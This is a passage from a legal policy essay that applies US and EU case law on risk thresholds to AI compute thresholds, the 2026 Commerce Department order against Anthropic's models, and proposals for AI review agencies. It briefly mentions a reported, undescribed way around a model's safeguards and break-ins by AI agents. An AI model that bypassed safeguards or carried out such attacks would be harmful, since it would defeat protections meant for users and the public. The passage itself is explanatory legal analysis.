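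The Court rejected the limit by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Stevens, writing for the largest group of the five, said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air despite the risks. OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left workers facing a significant risk that the new one would reduce. OSHA's theory would have let it impose enormous costs to control any of thousands of suspect substances, and Stevens doubted that the Constitution allowed Congress to give an agency so much power. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in dissent that requiring such a finding made workers bear the risk while scientists looked for better data.

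The lead and benzene decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Both let an agency act before anyone has proved harm, provided it finds a significant risk. The EPA had found one, whereas OSHA had assumed that any exposure was dangerous. Stevens added that an agency need not calculate an exact probability and may lean toward caution when it interprets data. In 1987 OSHA again adopted the limit of 1 part per million that the Court had struck down, this time with estimates of how many workers would die at the old limit. The 1987 limit is still in force.

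The benzene rule also set a lower threshold of 0.5 parts per million, above which employers had to measure exposure every three months and give workers medical examinations twice a year. Although this number was no better supported than the higher one, nobody challenged it in the Supreme Court, possibly because it required much less of the companies.

### An antibiotic in European animal feed

European judges took a similar position in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Scientists worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making a related human medicine useless. Researchers had found resistant bacteria in both animals and people but disagreed about how much resistance passed between them.

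Denmark banned the additive, and an EU scientific committee concluded that the Danish evidence did not justify the ban. The Council of the European Union, made up of national ministers, banned the additive across the EU anyway in December 1998. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued and lost.

The Court of First Instance held that EU institutions may act before scientists have fully demonstrated a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. They must assess the risk as thoroughly as the circumstances allow, using the best evidence available at the time. They also can't insist on zero risk, because no manufacturer could prove that a product carries none. The Council was free to disagree with the scientific committee, but it had to give reasons of comparable scientific weight.

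The EU's AI threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably pass this test. A court would consider only the evidence available when the law was adopted in 2024, so the later attacks by AI agents would not count. That evidence included scaling laws, steady improvement on tests, and some mixed laboratory results, which is more than conjecture. The developer's right to rebut the presumption also makes the threshold easier to defend. A complete ban on training above 10^25 FLOP would have been much harder to defend on the same evidence.

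### The 10^26 line as a statute

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois chose the 10^26-operation threshold themselves. A developer that challenged this number as irrational would almost certainly lose under the *Beach* test. A court could suppose that larger models tend to be more capable, that the number spares universities and startups, or that an operation count is easy to check, and the legislature would need no record to support these reasons. A company that trained a model with 1.01 × 10^26 operations couldn't win by pointing to a rival's harmless-looking model at 0.99 × 10^26, because that is a dispute about the line's exact position.

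The bargaining that raised California's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million would not matter either. In *Beach*, the U.S. Supreme Court called a legislature's actual motive "constitutionally irrelevant." One reason the Court supplied for the cable exemption was that small systems might not be worth regulating, and a judge could say much the same about developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

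A free-speech challenge would be more serious. SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the part of another California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. A plan for testing a model expresses less of a political opinion than those reports did, so California may well win. But moving the threshold would not answer this challenge, because the company would be objecting to the duty to publish.

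Passing the *Beach* test is very little evidence that a line is a good one. Thomas wrote that courts have no license to judge the "wisdom, fairness, or logic" of a legislature's choices. Critics who think computation is a poor measure of danger have to persuade legislators, because a court won't consider that argument.

### The same line as an agency rule

No court has reviewed an agency's choice of 10^26 as a threshold. Biden set it by executive order, and the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply to a president. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule with the same number in September 2024 but never finished it. In January 2025 it used the number in an export rule on model weights, and four months later announced that it would rescind that rule.

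Suppose Congress told the department to set a computation threshold for models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, and the department chose 10^26 in December 2026. The department would have much more evidence than anyone had in 2023, but its record would still have gaps.

| What a court would examine | What the department could cite | Where its case is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Whether computation indicates danger | Scaling laws, and the tendency of larger models to be more capable | GPT-5 seems to have stayed under the line, and small distilled models can approach large ones |
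| Whether the risk is significant | The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, laboratory results on biology and hacking, and cases of criminal misuse | Nobody has published a comparison of models above and below 10^26 in the same conditions |
| Why it chose 10^26 | How many models its staff can review, what a training run costs, and consistency with three state laws | The original reason has expired |
| Why it rejected well-known alternatives | Developers can estimate operations before training but can't test a model until later | A threshold on a company's research spending also works before training |
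| What counts toward the total | California's definition, which includes fine-tuning | Training runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release |

The original reason for setting Biden's reporting threshold at 10^26 operations was that no existing model had reached it, so Lawfare expected the requirement to give the government insight into the systems companies were developing. Grok 3 and other models have since passed the threshold. If a department reused it with the same explanation, that explanation would contradict the evidence, which is one of the faults listed in *State Farm*.

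A company would probably quote Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no finding in machine-learning research suggests that models above 10^26 operations are particularly likely to be capable of catastrophe. They accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they think the compute threshold is becoming a worse one as developers rely more on other ways to improve a model. They would rather apply the rules to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research. An agency would be taking a risk if it ignored such a well-known alternative, although *State Farm* does not require it to discuss every conceivable one.

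Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what should happen if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model with fewer than 10^26 operations. The old model's training arguably contributed to the new one. They say such questions have answers, but a regulator has to choose one of several and state it clearly.

The department would not have to prove that 10^26 was better than 9 × 10^25. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), telephone companies objected to percentages that the FCC used as a rough sign of local competition. The D.C. Circuit upheld the percentages because an agency doesn't need to pinpoint the best threshold. The threshold has to fall within a reasonable range, and the agency has to explain how it relates to the problem. This is the distinction between an arbitrary point and an arbitrary range.

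A rule that only required reports would probably survive. The department could say that it needs the information to learn where serious risk begins, and that the largest training runs are a sensible place to look. To require a license, it would have to show that the covered models pose a significant risk and that licensing would reduce it. The evidence on cyberattacks might be enough, but the evidence on biological weapons is thinner. The extreme severity of the feared harm would help the department under *Ethyl*, though a court that followed the benzene case closely might still want some estimate of its probability.

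The department would have the most difficulty defending its line if it reasoned that nobody has proved any amount of computation safe, and therefore set the line as low as industry could bear. That was OSHA's policy on carcinogens. MIRI's argument for a treaty line at 10^24 operations is rather similar, because it also relies on not knowing where the danger begins. Congress could adopt such a line, but an agency would need a statute that clearly allowed it.

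A court could also strike the rule down if the record showed that officials had moved the number to quiet a company's objections and Congress had not told them to consider those objections.

### The end of judicial deference on what statutes mean

The judges in *Ethyl* gave "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the words "will endanger." In 1984 the Supreme Court made such deference a general rule in *Chevron*, requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. It abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find the agency's view persuasive.

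*Loper Bright* did not change the *State Farm* test. Courts still defer to an agency's reasonable judgments about facts and policy. Congress can also expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details, and a court then checks only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

The wording of an AI statute therefore matters a great deal, because the best reading of a word is rarely a specific number. In her dissent, for example, Justice Elena Kagan asked when a chain of amino acids becomes a "protein." The Food and Drug Administration counts a chain as a protein if it has more than 40 amino acids. If Congress ordered reviews of "frontier models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department interpreted the phrase to mean models above 10^26 operations, a judge might find nothing in the word "frontier" to support that figure. If Congress instead told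 the department to set a computation threshold and update it, the judge would ask only whether the choice was reasonable.

At the oral argument, Kagan used a future AI law as an example of the problem, since Congress can't foresee how the technology will develop and judges know little about it. Congress can address much of this by expressly granting the agency power. The grant should probably say that the agency may lower the threshold as well as raise it, and that potential harm is enough reason to act. A licensing scheme would also need especially clear authority, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies may not decide questions of vast economic and political importance based on vague language.

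A court might decide *Ethyl* the same way today. The D.C. Circuit deferred to the EPA, but it also argued from the dictionary and the rest of the act that the agency's reading was correct. Two of the three judges on the original panel, however, had read the same words the other way. Without deference, whether an agency can rely on a phrase like "significant risk" depends more on which judges hear the case.

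### Decisions without a published line

In the 1880s San Francisco required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's supervisors. The ordinance gave no grounds for granting or refusing it. The supervisors refused about 200 Chinese applicants and accepted nearly all those who were not Chinese. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) the Supreme Court ruled against the city. It objected both to the discrimination and to the supervisors' power to decide without guidance or restraint. A ban on wooden laundries above a certain size might have been crude, but it would have been harder for the supervisors to abuse.

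In 2026 the American government had an almost equally open-ended power over AI models. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Amazon's security researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. The order followed within about a day. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30.

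Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings. The government relied on export law, but lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who uses a model on an American server has received an export, since the software never leaves the country. Most decisions under the export statute are exempt from arbitrary-and-capricious review, so Anthropic could not simply demand the explanation that *State Farm* requires. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing instead that the government had exceeded its legal powers.

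The order came three months after the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, in a dispute over limits the company wanted on the use of its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, but says the argument for a proper process doesn't depend on that suspicion. This seems right, because if the security concern was sound, the lack of a published standard also hurt the government, which could not show that it would have treated another company the same way.

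Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the government accepted the release of Fable 5 only after long negotiations, in which Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate the filters that make the model refuse dangerous requests. So officials seem to have looked at evidence, but a company that wasn't part of the negotiations couldn't learn much from the outcome. The same solution also won't work for open models, because users can train such filters out.

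The government's pre-release reviews of new models were no clearer. Trump's June order had described them as voluntary. In late July, with a final framework reportedly close, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) said companies still didn't know how a review would work, which models counted as frontier models, or whether the system was really voluntary. The last doubt was reasonable, because a company that declined a review in July knew what the Commerce Department had done in June.

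In the autumn the White House and several leading companies published a joint commitment on frontier AI, which was also voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, called it a positive step toward self-regulation that left other questions about governing frontier AI open. A week later, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) argued that the government's own power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. A government that can withdraw a model without giving reasons could use that power against a company whose chatbot criticized it. People who distrust regulation therefore have a reason to prefer a published threshold to an unwritten one, even if they think the threshold is poorly chosen.

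Amodei's proposal for outside tests, with a government power to block models that fail, would replace this with a defined process. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process, but the process would also protect its competitors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. A right to sue is much less useful if the statute doesn't define what makes a model unsafe, because the judge then has no standard to compare the decision with.

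### The case for letting officials decide

Fixed numerical thresholds would not have helped with the problem that reportedly alarmed the government in June, which was a way around a model's safeguards. Such a workaround can be discovered after release, and it has nothing to do with how many operations went into training. An official who can examine the particular model, its safeguards and its users has a chance of responding sensibly to a danger that nobody listed in advance.

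Rules also take a long time to make. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on lead, and the full court upheld them in March 1976. The government first proposed automatic protection for car passengers in 1969 and was still in court over it 14 years later, after some 60 official notices. Even on the slowest estimate of how quickly training methods improve, the computation needed for a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in the time the lead rule took, so a carefully justified threshold could be useless by the time the last appeal ended.

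The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). It allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to decide a case on a principle it had not announced beforehand, because an agency can't foresee every problem and may know too little about a new one to commit itself to a fixed rule. Both reasons apply well to frontier AI. But the commission had given its reasons, and the company could challenge them in court. Neither was true of the Commerce Department's letter, so *Chenery* supports deciding case by case but not what happened in June.

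Drug approval shows how regulators can use judgment without being arbitrary. No law sets a maximum number of side effects. Officials weigh each drug's benefits against its risks under a statute that specifies what kind of evidence a company must provide, and they explain their decisions. They also handle many applications a year, so companies can learn from earlier decisions. AI regulators would build up precedents more slowly, because only a handful of developers would be releasing models, and those models would be very different. They would also have to keep some of their reasons secret to avoid teaching people how to misuse a model.

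Rasser proposes a statutory review agency with emergency powers designed for AI and protection against capture by industry. The usual objection is that companies or politicians would take control of such an agency. Rasser replies that the present arrangement already has this weakness, since officials acted in June on one company's unverified claims about another company's product. Companies or politicians could still gain more control over a permanent agency than over a series of improvised decisions, which is a reason to make the agency publish its criteria and answer to a court.

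Congress could also combine a published threshold with official judgment, using the threshold as the first filter. A developer whose model fell below the threshold could release it without asking anyone, and a developer above it would know what the testers would look for. Officials would still need an emergency power to stop dangerous models below the threshold. Congress could let them act at once, but have the order lapse after a few weeks unless they showed a judge their evidence. The government could still have stopped Fable 5 under such a law, but it would have had to explain why.
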